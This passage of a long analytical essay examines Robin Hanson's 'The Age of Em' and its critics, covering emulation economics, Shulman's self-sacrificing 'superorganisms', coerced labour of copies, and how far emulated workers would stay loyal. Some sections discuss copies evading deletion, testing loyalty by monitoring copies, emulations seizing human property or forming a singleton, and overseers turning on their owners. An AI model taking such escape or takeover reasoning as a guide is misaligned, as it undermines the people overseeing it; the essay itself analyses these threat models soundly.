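When a customer telephones, the sales agent has to run at human speed, so a ten-minute call lasts nearly a week for the engineers. They have plenty of time to prepare answers, but the agent comes back to colleagues who have had a week of work and gossip. After a few dozen calls, the agent would have missed most of a year of their lives and would probably have made friends with other sales agents.

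### What is left for people, and for how long

Biological humans cannot earn a living in this scenario. Hanson expects them to live on investment income, much as retired people do now, away from the hot, crowded cities. He told Fitch that humans would be pushed to the margins, as farmers were by industry, and that parents might want their children to become emulations, as farming families once sent theirs to the city.

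The era would last only a year or two by the calendar, or 1,000 to 2,000 years for a typical emulation. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in one year and 17-million-fold in two. Hanson infers the era's length from the pattern of earlier eras, so it is at least as uncertain as his growth forecast. If the same number of doublings took 18 months each, the era would last 18 to 36 years.

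Hanson says little about what would follow this era, and he doesn't promise that people would survive even that long. After a 2016 debate with Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, reported that Hanson had given a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year. In a comment on Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had meant at most 30%.

Caplan argues that even a small risk per generation becomes serious when emulations think fast. If each generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, he calculates that the chance is around 40% per calendar year, which requires about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, a calendar year would contain 40 generations of 25 subjective years each, and the chance would be 18%, which is still high. The calculation also assumes that the danger depends on how much time the emulations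 experience. If the danger came mainly from human politics or the breakdown of human institutions, which move at human speed, the risk per calendar year could be much lower.

### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took up the subject in two essays in 2021. One of them, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, keeps the features of *The Age of Em* that follow from copying and speed, including explosive growth and temporary copies that retire at low speed. Karnofsky finds the book overly specific in many places and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with it.

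He also describes uses for copying outside ordinary work. Someone deciding whether to take up meditation could first have a copy try it for several years at high speed. Social scientists could compare copies of the same person in different schools or cities, which would make their experiments smaller, cheaper and more conclusive.

Karnofsky leaves open whether life for digital people would be good or bad. Whoever controls a virtual environment could abolish hunger, disease and violence for those who live there, or could have almost unlimited power over them. *Digital People FAQ*, the companion essay on his blog Cold Takes, describes a fairly hopeful beginning in which the law treats digital people as full persons. Each has a prepaid contract with a server company that lasts until at least 100 years after the original person's birth, and new copies need a similar guarantee of a reasonably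 long life. If the law instead let server owners run anything on their servers, people could copy themselves and experiment on the copies or force them to work.

Such a law would greatly change Hanson's economy. An employer might have to pay in advance for 70 years of server time before a copy of a 30-year-old could do an hour's work. Few employers would make copies for an afternoon's work unless the law let the copies retire at very slow speeds for the rest of their contracts. The poverty in *The Age of Em* therefore depends on cheap copying being legal as well as technically possible.

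Hanson and Karnofsky also disagree about whether emulations or advanced AI will come first. Karnofsky thinks digital people could arrive within decades because advanced AI might speed up the necessary research. If so, AI would probably be doing much of the work before any emulated workers existed, and Hanson's forecasts would apply to fewer jobs.

### Caplan on rigour

Caplan published ten criticisms of the book on Econlib in June 2016. He was willing to grant that emulation would work, but he thought Hanson's reasoning from there "simply isn't very rigorous".

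In a shorter assessment, also on Econlib, Caplan complains that Hanson ignores biological humans. He estimates that they get about 2% of the book, although they would own most of the wealth and, in his view, ultimately be in charge. He also doubts that simulated people would be conscious, and thinks Hanson assumes without argument that they are as human as anyone else. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that so little happens to biological humans during the era that giving them equal space would have made for a very short book. This is reasonable if the era lasts a year or two, but the omission would be serious if it lasted for decades, because biological humans would then have time to vote, go to court and pass on their fortunes.

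Caplan calls the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". Hanson bases part of his case on 3D printers, some of which can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. Caplan answers that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, would prevent a whole economy from doubling that fast. Hanson replies that people could have made similar objections before farming or industry, and that a city that removed these obstacles might soon dominate the world. But the printer example leaves out the factories that make computer chips, which emulations would need most.

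The most important disagreement is about personality. Hanson uses evidence about ordinary people to predict how emulations would behave, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, unusual minority. Caplan asks why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who have little private life and never complain. If they did, most of what Hanson writes about love, religion and office politics would be wrong.

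Hanson points out that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that people have worked very long hours before. Men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. The 12-hour day he expects for emulations comes to 72 hours over a six-day week. He and Caplan also disagree about whether owners would enslave emulations and use pain to make them work.

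Hanson partly agrees with Caplan. In his interview with Fitch, he said that schools and large organisations already reward conformity, and that emulations would probably be even more docile and less creative. But he thinks the workers would remain recognisably human.

The two then tried to settle the matter by checking five random pages. Caplan, who describes the exercise on Econlib, picked 23 quotations from them and concluded that Hanson was about 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four of the quotations and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63%. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's belief in robot-like workers, and without those the figure fell to 31%. This is a small sample from half of the book, and it measures only how far two economists agree. But it shows how much of the book's detail depends on the kind of person employers would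 choose to copy.

### Alexander on whether the workers would stay human

Alexander liked the book and accepted much of its economics. He was less impressed by Hanson's examples of successful forecasting. Most were forecasts of simple quantities only 10 to 30 years ahead. The main exception was a set of 28 predictions that the engineer John Watkins made in 1900 about life a century later, and Alexander judged only eight of them even partly right.

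Alexander's main objection is that competition would lead employers to alter workers' minds as well as choose hard-working people. He thinks even the small "tweaks" Hanson allows would be enough to remove most of what makes the workers human. Drugs can already suppress sexual desire or sharpen concentration. Engineers could make similar changes to one part of an emulation's brain without bodily side effects, test each change on thousands of identical subjects, and restore a saved copy if something went wrong. An employer who controlled a worker's reward centre, the part of the brain that produces pleasure, could make the worker want nothing except its task. Alexander expects the result to be workers who "would no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay".

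In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. He argued that breaks make even motivated people more productive, and that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who build good relationships often do better than those who attend only to the immediate task, and love and sex help to form relationships. Hanson's example was Alexander himself, a psychiatrist who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, and whom employers would want to copy much as he is. Hanson did not promise that this would hold in later eras.

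This is a good answer for jobs that need judgement and for the first generation of emulations, but it is weaker for the copies that do most of the work in Hanson's scenario. A copy that exists for an hour needs no holiday and little social life, and has less need to let its mind wander. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a tweak that raised output by 10% would let its owner undercut every rival. The era may last only a year or two, but researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as more than a thousand years in which to find such tweaks. Hanson thinks they would find more of them over time but that the extra ones might not add much value. However, he gives no strong evidence that the search would fail.

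Hanson was still speaking about the scenario in 2026, at a Foresight Institute meeting in Puerto Rico. In a post on Overcoming Bias written after the book, he raised his estimate of the chance that the book will be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. He argued that other software would take over mental work gradually, one kind of task at a time, and that emulations would then win back many jobs because they could run on the same hardware. He thought the book would still be relevant even if emulations earned only 10% of the world's income. But he reached 80% by dismissing the possibility that a few insights could produce software able to do nearly all mental work. Language models now do a wide range of work with broadly the same method, which makes that possibility much harder to dismiss.

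## Evolutionary argument about self-sacrificing groups of copies

Investors who choose whom to copy also shape the values of the emulated population, as Hanson argued in 1994. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) to groups of related copies whose members would give up their own existence for shared aims. He called these groups superorganisms and thought they might come to make up most of the emulated population and even establish a world government.

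### Selection for hard or short lives

Natural selection changes human values slowly, because a generation takes decades and children differ from their parents. Emulations could multiply as fast as factories build hardware, and each copy would start with the same values as its original. Hanson therefore expected evolution to become a powerful force in human history again, and most emulations to soon be copies of the few people who value life even when it is hard.

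He expected attitudes to death to change in the same way. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 to make and has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000. If it fails, it runs out of money and loses its hardware. Many people would refuse to make such copies because nine in ten would die. Others would think each failure no worse than forgetting a drunken party. A family that accepts these deaths and sends out a thousand copies at a time roughly doubles its money in each round. After ten rounds it is about a thousand times richer, while a family that refuses has gained nothing.

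However, emulations that multiplied just because they liked having many copies would become numerous for a while and then lose out. Hanson expected the winners to be those that earned the highest long-term return on their spending, including spending on new copies, skills and leisure. They would give up any comfort that did not pay for itself. He thought the desire for children might be the hardest value to change, even though raising a child would be a poor investment when an adult copy could start work at once.

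### Shulman's argument in steps

Hanson's selection works even if no copy cares about any other. Shulman adds the advantages of copies that do:

1. A group regularly saves the states of its emulations and finds the one that works best, when the mind is rested and neither distracted nor bored.
2. Whenever a short job comes in, the group starts a fresh copy from that state and deletes it when the job is done. For a longer job, one copy first learns what the work requires. The group then saves that copy and uses it as the starting point for others, which each do a part.
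3. The group trains thousands or millions of copies by different methods, tests them, keeps the best as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest. It also tries changes to the software that imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of these would damage the mind, but a few might improve it.
4. Emulations that care mainly about their own survival would try to escape deletion. Members of a superorganism would accept it, so their group could use all these methods freely.
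5. Once copying has driven wages down to subsistence, a group with even a modest advantage can outbid self-concerned emulations for the hardware they need to exist.
6. A state could ban such groups, but the ban would slow its economy. If economies can double in weeks, a state without a ban would soon be far more powerful. The others would have to lift their bans or accept its influence, which might include military force.
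7. Most emulations would therefore end up in superorganisms, unless some world authority could control the competition.

Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from their discoveries. If a better-trained emulation were copied without limit, whoever had paid for its training would earn little from it. Patents and copyrights might prevent this, but pirates would have an enormous incentive to infringe them, because labour costs businesses much more than software does. Members of a superorganism could limit their own numbers without a court to enforce the limit.

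In the Oxford talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) compared these groups to social insects and to the cells of a body. He also applied the argument to any software that could replace human workers in almost every kind of job.

### What restarting is worth

Suppose an emulation does 10 units of work an hour at its best. If it lives an ordinary life, it works 12 of every 24 hours and averages 7 units an hour, because it gets tired and bored. It does 84 units a day, or 3.5 for each hour its hardware runs.

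A superorganism instead runs the peak state in copies that last one hour each. Each copy spends six minutes reading its instructions and works for the other 54. If its performance drops by 0.1% a minute, as Hanson reports for real workers, it completes about 8.7 units. The group gets 2.5 times as much work from the same hardware. These figures are invented, but the result is within the twofold to threefold saving that Hanson expects from short-lived copies. Shulman expects a "severalfold" gain on tasks that take less than about an hour.

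If hardware rents for $1 an hour, a unit of work costs the ordinary emulation 29 cents and the group 11.5 cents. Once competition among such groups pushes the price down to 11.5 cents, the ordinary emulation earns 40 cents for every dollar of rent. If the group were only 5% more productive, the ordinary emulation would earn 95 cents per dollar, so its savings would last longer but still run out.

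The advantage shrinks quickly if the work takes much preparation. If each copy needed 38 minutes of its hour to learn about the job, the group would do no better than the ordinary emulation. Saving a copy after it has prepared helps only if enough work follows. Ten hours spent studying a client's files add a tenth to the total running time of a hundred-hour job, but triple that of a five-hour job.

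Restarting raises output only once, while gains from training can compound. If each month-long round of trials raised output by 2%, 35 rounds would double it, and emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would finish them in about 25 hours. Real gains would probably shrink with each round. Part of every winner's score would also be luck, which its copies would not inherit. Shulman points out that some training methods would work on any emulation, so rivals could use them too. The group would gain most from methods that worked only on its own members.

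### Who would accept deletion

Shulman's argument does not require all members of a superorganism to share one philosophy. Some might agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Psychological continuity is the chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to their later self. Someone with a broad version of this view might regard being deleted and replaced with a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting a night out. Others might fear death but accept it for a cause. A soldier ready to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

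Even an emulation that cared only about its own future might want its copies to care about one another. If Ann makes two copies and cares about both equally, she will get more of what she wants if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself. So she has a reason to train them that way.

As evidence that some people already hold such views, Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that in 2020, 35% of 1,575 philosophers chose survival and 40% chose death. The 2020 survey covered a wider group, and among philosophers in departments comparable to those of 2009, slightly more still chose survival than death, 36% to 34%. The 2020 survey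 also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of 1,016 philosophers, 27% thought the person would survive and 54% thought they would die.

These answers are only loosely relevant to short-lived copies. As Shulman notes, the teletransporter question concerns a person's future self, not other copies of the same original. Nobody remembers a one-hour copy's experiences after it is deleted. But the copying argument does not require most people to accept deletion. If only one person in 10,000 did, the world would still have about 800,000 candidates. A more serious problem is that someone who accepts deletion in a survey might change their mind as a copy with one minute left.

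### Loyalty from a saved state

The same method could produce workers whose loyalties are known in advance. In Shulman's account, all copies made from one saved state start with the same motives. Examiners give copies psychological tests, put them in staged situations and monitor the emulation software directly until they understand the saved state's loyalties clearly. They then make as many copies as they need. Because experience might gradually change a copy's values, each one works for a limited time, then is ended with its consent and replaced by a fresh copy of the tested state.

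Employers can't do this with people, because testing a job applicant shows only what one person is like on one day, and that person goes on changing for years. Even a huge number of tests of copies would leave some risk. Suppose examiners offer a bribe to 10,000 copies of a guard, varying the circumstances slightly, and none accepts. The true rate of acceptance could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 traitors among a billion guards. Identical guards may also fail together, because a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest.

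In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot distinguish from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test, which would make it more loyal even when the situation was real. Such a test is a weaker threat to a copy that will end within the hour anyway, unless it cares about what happens to its family of copies.

The template also has to keep learning. A police officer restored from last year's saved state does not know this year's laws, so someone has to teach the template and then test it again. Each update could change its values, so a fixed state provides less protection the more often its knowledge goes out of date.

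### War, police and treaties

Shulman argues that superorganisms would take military risks that other societies would not. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. For attackers who care about their own survival, the war is a disaster because each of them faces a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, losing 90% of its members is no worse than the deletions of an ordinary day, because it can use the spoils of war to build new hardware and replace them.

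This example makes rebuilding look easier than it would be. A strike that removed nine-tenths of the emulations would probably also destroy most of the computers, power stations and chip factories. An economy cut to a tenth of its size has to double a little over three times to recover. That takes just over three months if it doubles every month, but five years if it doubles every 18 months. A third power could attack in the meantime. Hanson argued in 1994 that soldiers with backups need not fear death, but that their commanders would still have to worry about losing bodies and brains. Deterrence would therefore be weaker against a superorganism but would not disappear.

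Within a country, a government could copy one tested emulation billions of times to staff its army, civil service and police. Shulman suggests that there might be one such copy for each of the other residents. This force could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, limit experiments on emulations or protect a liberal constitution. It could also maintain what he calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Watching everyone would be expensive, since one inspector per resident, running at the same speed, would need as much hardware as the residents.

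Two governments that distrust each other could use the same technique to enforce a treaty. Each supplies copies from its own superorganism to joint inspection teams, which work inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. All members of a team see the same information, and each can independently warn the outside world of a violation. Other messages are public and short, so nobody can hide a code in them. The governments regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, which erases any secrets they have learned that might help one side attack the other. Shulman argues that if many governments joined, the result could be a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent threats to its control.

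Shulman thinks superorganisms would probably want a singleton because it could end the competition that produced them. The philosopher Bostrom had warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unchecked competition could gradually remove what people value. Shulman says the losses could include happiness, humour and conscious experience. Suppose emulations that never joke finish 1% more work. If wages only just cover the cost of hardware, emulations that joke can't pay their rent, and humour disappears even if everyone likes it. Consciousness could also disappear if some altered mind did the same work without it, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

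Competition could also force groups to adopt changes that raised output at the risk of insanity or altered values. A group that refused might fall below subsistence. In space, colonists might use nearly all the resources they found to expand faster, leaving little for lives worth living. Shulman concludes that superorganisms make it easier for a singleton with bad values to take over, but also easier to stop endless competition. However, groups might already have lost most human values by the time they form a singleton.

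### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) accepted that creatures with shared values coordinate better, though perhaps not by much. He saw no reason to expect one or a few groups to rule the world. He objected that a group built from a single template wastes what its copies learn. If one copy of a nurse spends five years in a burns unit and another spends five years with premature babies, engineers may have no easy way to combine the two minds. The copy with the best average across all jobs may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

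A superorganism could keep a separate template for each job. In a note added to his post, Hanson expects much the same of ordinary labour markets, where all workers doing a given range of tasks would be copies of one intensely trained emulation. These workers would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. But the nurse's templates would have five years of different experiences, and their values might have diverged along with their skills.

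Shared values would not guarantee coordination either. Suppose two copies of a fire chief want to save as many lives as possible. If they lose contact, they may send every engine to the same fire, and if they have seen different reports, they may disagree about which building is in the most danger. Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that every part of a large system could store using almost no resources. He doubts that anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it so neatly, and thinks that finding and correcting differences could take a lot of resources. He also notes that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to work in loyal teams. Making them even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

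Hanson believes that contracts, property and trade could achieve most of the gains more cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not produce enough, and they did not need devotion to a common cause to farm it well. An emulation could agree to a copy's terms before the copy exists, including that the copy's life ends when it can no longer pay for it. There would be some selection for emulations that accept such deals peacefully, but much less than devotion to a superorganism would require. A superorganism would need property rights anyway, to stop other families from stealing from its members or enslaving them. Once courts enforce those rights between families, enforcing them within a family costs little more.

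Hanson's last objection is that larger groups tend to be less united. The parts of a single brain share values more closely than the members of a family or a species do, and a team or a firm is more united than a nation. If agreeing on values becomes easier, groups might therefore grow somewhat larger than they are now, but he sees no reason to expect them to include the whole world.

### Which premises decide the matter

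Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of self-sacrifice. Shulman defines a superorganism by its shared aims, but his productivity calculations require only that copies accept deletion. The plumber in Hanson's scenario, who splits into 1,000 copies each morning, might regard the end of 999 of them as forgetting and care only about having the afternoon off. A market could fill with such people without any group acting as one. The first five steps of Shulman's argument are therefore fairly convincing as a prediction that most emulations would accept deletion, provided that hardware is cheap and much of the work needs little preparation, but much less convincing as a prediction of political unity.

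The step about competing states depends on how economies grow. Suppose one state allows disposable copies and gets the 2.5-fold gain from the example, while another allows emulations but bans disposable copies. In the simple growth model described earlier, where firms buy workers as hardware, the gain raises the growth rate by a factor of about 1.8. If the state with the ban doubles its output every 18 months, its rival grows ten times as much over six years. In Hanson's more cautious model, the same gain eventually raises output about threefold, after which the growth rate is the same as before. Many countries today remain independent despite having neighbours with three times their output. A ban would be disastrous only in some models, or if the permissive state kept making gains from training.

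Hanson's argument about scale is weak evidence about organisations whose members can be copied, because it relies on organisations whose members could not be. The human body holds together tens of trillions of cells that are nearly exact genetic copies. But a cell's genes hardly change during its life, whereas an emulation's memories change every minute. In his 1994 article, Hanson also suggested that a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the others, including in its values. He compared this with identical twins, who he said differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart.

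*The Age of Em*, published five years after the reply, is closer to Shulman on some points. Hanson expects emulations to trust their copy families more than people now trust even an identical twin. He thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, partly because they could give sensitive jobs to short-lived copies of themselves. Police copies could search private records and report only the crimes they found, which is close to Shulman's idea for inspectors. But he still expects changing coalitions of families to dominate politics. These arguments seem to support a world of several large families, each more united than a modern firm, better than a world with only one.

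A dictatorship within one country would need much less. A ruler with enough hardware could save the state of one devoted officer and staff a police force with copies, whichever kind of emulation did best in the market. Each copy would have to stay loyal for only one shift, but someone would have to update the officer's knowledge without changing the officer's loyalties.

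## Evidence from history and psychology on whether emulations would stay loyal

A ruler with a police force of copies, or a firm staffed by one copy family, needs those copies to stay loyal. Nobody can test an emulation's loyalty yet, so the evidence is indirect. Economic historians have studied how people behaved when others owned their labour, and psychologists have studied how much identical twins differ. Caplan and Hanson argued about the historical evidence in the summer of 2016, after Caplan reviewed *The Age of Em*.

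### Caplan's case for docile slaves

On Econlib, Caplan predicted that most emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He thinks few people would see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them, and their first owners would decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies lived in. In his view, a selfish owner who can choose docile workers would hold back from treating them as slaves only if he were unsure how much they could do. Copying removes that uncertainty, because the owner can give a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel and then hold all later copies to the same standard under threat of pain. Caplan sees little danger of rebellion, because owners would breed emulations for docility as farmers breed livestock. He considers this a good outcome because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

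The point about uncertainty is meant to explain why real slave owners often added rewards to threats. Caplan (2016) imagines an owner who threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile, and who would then have to kill nine out of ten. An owner of a thousand copies of one tested worker could instead set the quota just below what every copy can manage.

Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* that employers hardly ever use pain today, so it is probably a poor motivator in advanced jobs. Caplan, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, answered that free workers would quit if employers hurt them, so the rarity of pain today is no evidence of how well it would motivate workers who can't quit. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody gets such work out of them with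 threats. Caplan thinks torture would make even these people more productive if they couldn't leave.

His main example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. But they received prizes, cars and country houses when they succeeded, and many of them wanted their country to have the weapon. They also couldn't fake success, because detonating the bomb would show whether it worked. An owner seldom has such a clear way to check a lawyer's or a manager's work.

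### Where coerced labour paid

Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery. His *The Future of Slavery* treats control over a person's actions, income and pain as separate rights, which owners have combined in several ways. The last column of the table applies his scheme to emulations.

| Arrangement | What the owner controls | Past examples | Possible emulated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Actions, income and pain | Galley rowing, silver mining, cotton picking | A copy forced through a routine task |
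| Mixed control | The job, but few details of how the slave does it | Household slaves, complex jobs | A manager with privileges and savings |
| Debt | A claim on income | Slaves in southern US cities who paid owners a fixed sum and a share of their earnings | A copy working off a loan for its hardware |
| Ransom | Nothing after the sale | Captives who bought themselves back with the help of associates | A copy family buying a member's freedom |

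Hanson expects full control to be efficient for only a few jobs in an emulated economy, because most jobs would be complex. For complex jobs, he thinks lenders could get what they want through debt, without damaging motivation as slavery does.

Fenoaltea's *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* models this pattern by distinguishing work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care. Pain makes people work harder but not more carefully, and it requires a supervisor close by. It therefore suits mining better than skilled crafts, where slave owners more often offered rewards and eventual freedom.

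Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, study how threats affect the bargain between employer and worker. In simplified form, a worker accepts a job if

w − c(e) ≥ u − g

where w is the pay, c(e) is what the effort e costs the worker, u is the value of the best alternative and g is the harm the employer can threaten. A larger g lets the employer demand more effort for the same pay. In their model coercion does increase effort, as Caplan says, but it always lowers the total welfare of employer and worker. Workers with better alternatives suffer less of it.

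An emulation might have no alternative to working for its owner. If the owner controls the only computer that runs it, refusing work could mean deletion. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman 2010) argues that rebel groups' threats work mainly on less able recruits, because able people run away if coerced. An able emulation could not run away so easily, so it would lack a protection that skilled people have often had.

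Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2009) predicted that coercion works better in industries where workers don't have to invest in skills specific to one employer. Copying might weaken this limit on coercion, because an owner could treat one emulation well while it learned the firm's systems, save it, and then coerce copies made from that saved state.

Hanson got some of his history wrong. He wrote that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South. *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, a correction by the economist Bradley Hansen (2016), gives figures from at least 25% in Tennessee to as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson also suggested that weak credit markets might explain why owners did not turn their slaves into debtors, but Hansen points out that historians have found well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. That leaves the explanation Hanson preferred, that full control produced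 more on plantations. Growing economies also used forced labour. The historian Stanziani argues that Russia, Europe and the Indian Ocean region grew from the seventeenth century to the mid-nineteenth with wide use of bondage and legal limits on workers' freedom.

### What copying does to the comparison

Hanson's observation that most people in history were not slaves is weak evidence about emulations. Most slaves were captives of war, and through most of history their numbers fell without new wars, because raising a slave from childhood took too long to repay the cost. An owner of emulations would need only one productive slave, whose copies could staff an industry. Hanson accepts this and argues that the outcome will depend on which arrangement gets the most work done.

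Falling wages support his view. An owner gains from slavery only if a free worker costs more than a slave. In the earlier contract-lawyer example, a copy's hardware and upkeep cost $20,000 a year, while the wage started at $100,000 and fell to $22,000. An owner who enslaved a lawyer at the start would save $80,000 a year. By the end, the saving would be only $2,000. Supervision costing that much per lawyer would cancel it, as would a fall of about 9% in the quality or quantity of the work. Owners would therefore be most tempted to enslave emulations in the first years, before copying had brought wages down.

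The first volunteers would also have the most influence in those years. Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, notes that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the people scanned expect decent treatment or someone kills them against their will. This is a good argument about living volunteers, but their expectations would do little to protect copies made years later under a different government. The argument also doesn't cover cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, who could not bargain over terms. Hanson had suggested in 1994 that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, because legal permission to experiment on their brains might be easier to get.

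An owner who punished an emulation by deleting it would lose only the work done since the last saved state, whereas a planter who killed a slave destroyed an expensive asset. But employers in Hanson's and Shulman's scenarios choose workers who regard deletion as forgetting and so would have little reason to fear it. Owners would have to threaten these workers with pain instead, and such threats are least useful for careful work.

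Caplan's argument about information is strongest for short, repeated tasks, because the owner can compare thousands of copies doing the same thing. It is weak for research or management, where nobody knows in advance how much a good worker would achieve. The owner could also read the state of every simulated neuron, but this would probably not help much at first, because people could build an emulation without learning how neurons represent a wish to obey or to escape.

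The two also disagree about docility. Hanson found no data on whether docile slaves sold for more, though buyers did pay extra for a guarantee that a slave would not run away. In personality research, he found that docility belongs to a trait called passivity, which correlates with agreeableness but more strongly with neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low moods that makes people less productive. These are averages, so an employer who could choose among millions of candidates might still find a docile person who was calm and good at the job. Drugs or software changes might supply any docility that was still lacking, and for that reason Hughes, in his debate with Hanson, wanted laws against loyalty drugs and loyalty chips.

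Caplan's argument is therefore stronger for routine work in a country where slavery is legal, and Hanson's is stronger for long careers that require judgement. But short-lived copies do most of the work in Hanson's own scenario, so routine jobs might be more common than he allows.

### Integration and revolt

In his 1994 article, Hanson compared a revolt by uploads to short people rising up to kill all the tall ones. Short people don't do this because the killing could spread to other divisions, such as between blond people and everyone else, and because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities under another group's government, and slaves. Hanson concluded that uploads should live and work among ordinary people, and lend and sell through the same institutions. He advised against banishing them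 to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily, or owning them.

History fairly strongly supports his warning about ownership. About nine in ten people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue were slaves. They revolted in 1791 and founded independent Haiti in 1804. No revolt in the American South came close to succeeding, but free people there were well armed and outnumbered slaves in most states. Emulations in these scenarios would outnumber people by far more than the slaves of Saint-Domingue outnumbered their owners.

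The evidence that integration prevents violence is weaker. Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda shared a language, lived in the same villages and often intermarried, yet in 1994 many people helped kill their neighbours. Social ties probably make violence less likely, but a government or movement that wants violence can overcome them.

Differences in speed would make such ties harder to form. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a human owner's eight hours of sleep would last eleven months. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey considers an owner who checks on the workers once a day, which they would experience as about once every three years. He compares this to the longest sea voyages of past centuries and doubts that slavery worked well under such conditions. For a manager running at 8,000 times human speed, the gap between visits would be 22 years.

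The owner would have to appoint emulated overseers who run as fast as the workers, and would then depend on the overseers. In a close parallel, the sultans of medieval Egypt bought boys from distant countries, trained them as soldiers and relied on them because they had no local family to favour. These slave soldiers, the Mamluks, were often devoted to the master who had raised them and to the comrades they had trained with. After Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died, his Mamluks killed his heir in 1250, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. A guard of copies devoted to the founder of a dynasty of human owners might likewise turn against the founder's heirs.

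Free emulations would also live largely apart from people if they ran much faster, whatever the law said about mixing. During an hour's dinner with a human friend, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would either wait through about six weeks of its own time or, if it slowed down, miss six weeks of its colleagues' lives. Shared property law might protect humans more reliably than friendship. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, Hanson hopes that emulations will leave human wealth alone because taking it would threaten the legal and financial systems they use themselves. This would give even a very fast emulation a selfish reason to respect human property. But governments have often robbed one group while protecting everyone else's property. When Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290, the Crown took their houses and the debts that others owed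 them, and English property law survived.

### Small errors in the copy

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an emulation has its original's character. That might be false even if the scan recorded every connection. Hanson expected that emulations would go mad or attempt suicide if their models were not quite good enough, for example because the models handled the hormones that regulate emotion badly. Such failures would be obvious, but a smaller error might change what an emulation wants while leaving it fluent and intelligent.

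An emulation with small errors might still be recognisable as the original person but think, feel or learn differently. Drugs, small genetic differences and lack of sleep already affect people in this way. Benzodiazepines impair the formation of new memories, and common antidepressants change how people process emotion. A change of a single amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. Lack of sleep disrupts how the brain stores new memories.

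People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, so ordinary conversation may be a poor test for errors in an emulation's learning rules. Such errors would take effect over weeks or years. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore pass an interview with its original's family and only later become careless or dishonest, and every copy would share the error. Correcting a known error in the software would be easier for the emulation's owner than treating a patient, but someone would have to notice the error first.

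### Long lives, isolation and power

An accurate emulation would still change with experience. Hanson thought that very old uploads might go mad in some unknown way, and he assumed that people's values can drift with age. People can change their religion, politics or friends within an ordinary lifetime, and an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 60 years in 22 days. If someone trusted an emulation because they had known the original person, their knowledge of it would be decades out of date within a month, unless they kept replacing it with fresh copies.

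Isolation might turn a team against its owner without harming the team. Its managers would share the workers' daily life and hear from the owner only once in several years. McCluskey expects emulated managers to feel for their emulated employees for the same reason human managers feel for human ones. He is less sure that they would act as if they felt for humans. If he is right, a team could be kind, united and hard-working while caring less and less about its owner.

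Power would also strain an emulation's loyalty, because few originals would ever have had as much of it as their copies. Friends and employers know how the original behaved in an ordinary job, where a boss, a colleague or a court could object, but that is a poor guide to how a copy would behave if it commanded a million others and nobody could dismiss it. Even a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in a situation so different from any the person had faced.

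Uploads would also be harder to trust. People often rely on small, unintended signs in a face to detect lies, but Hanson pointed out that an upload might control its face deliberately. Torture could change an upload's mind without leaving a physical mark, so its friends might not know that anything had happened.

### How far copies would grow apart

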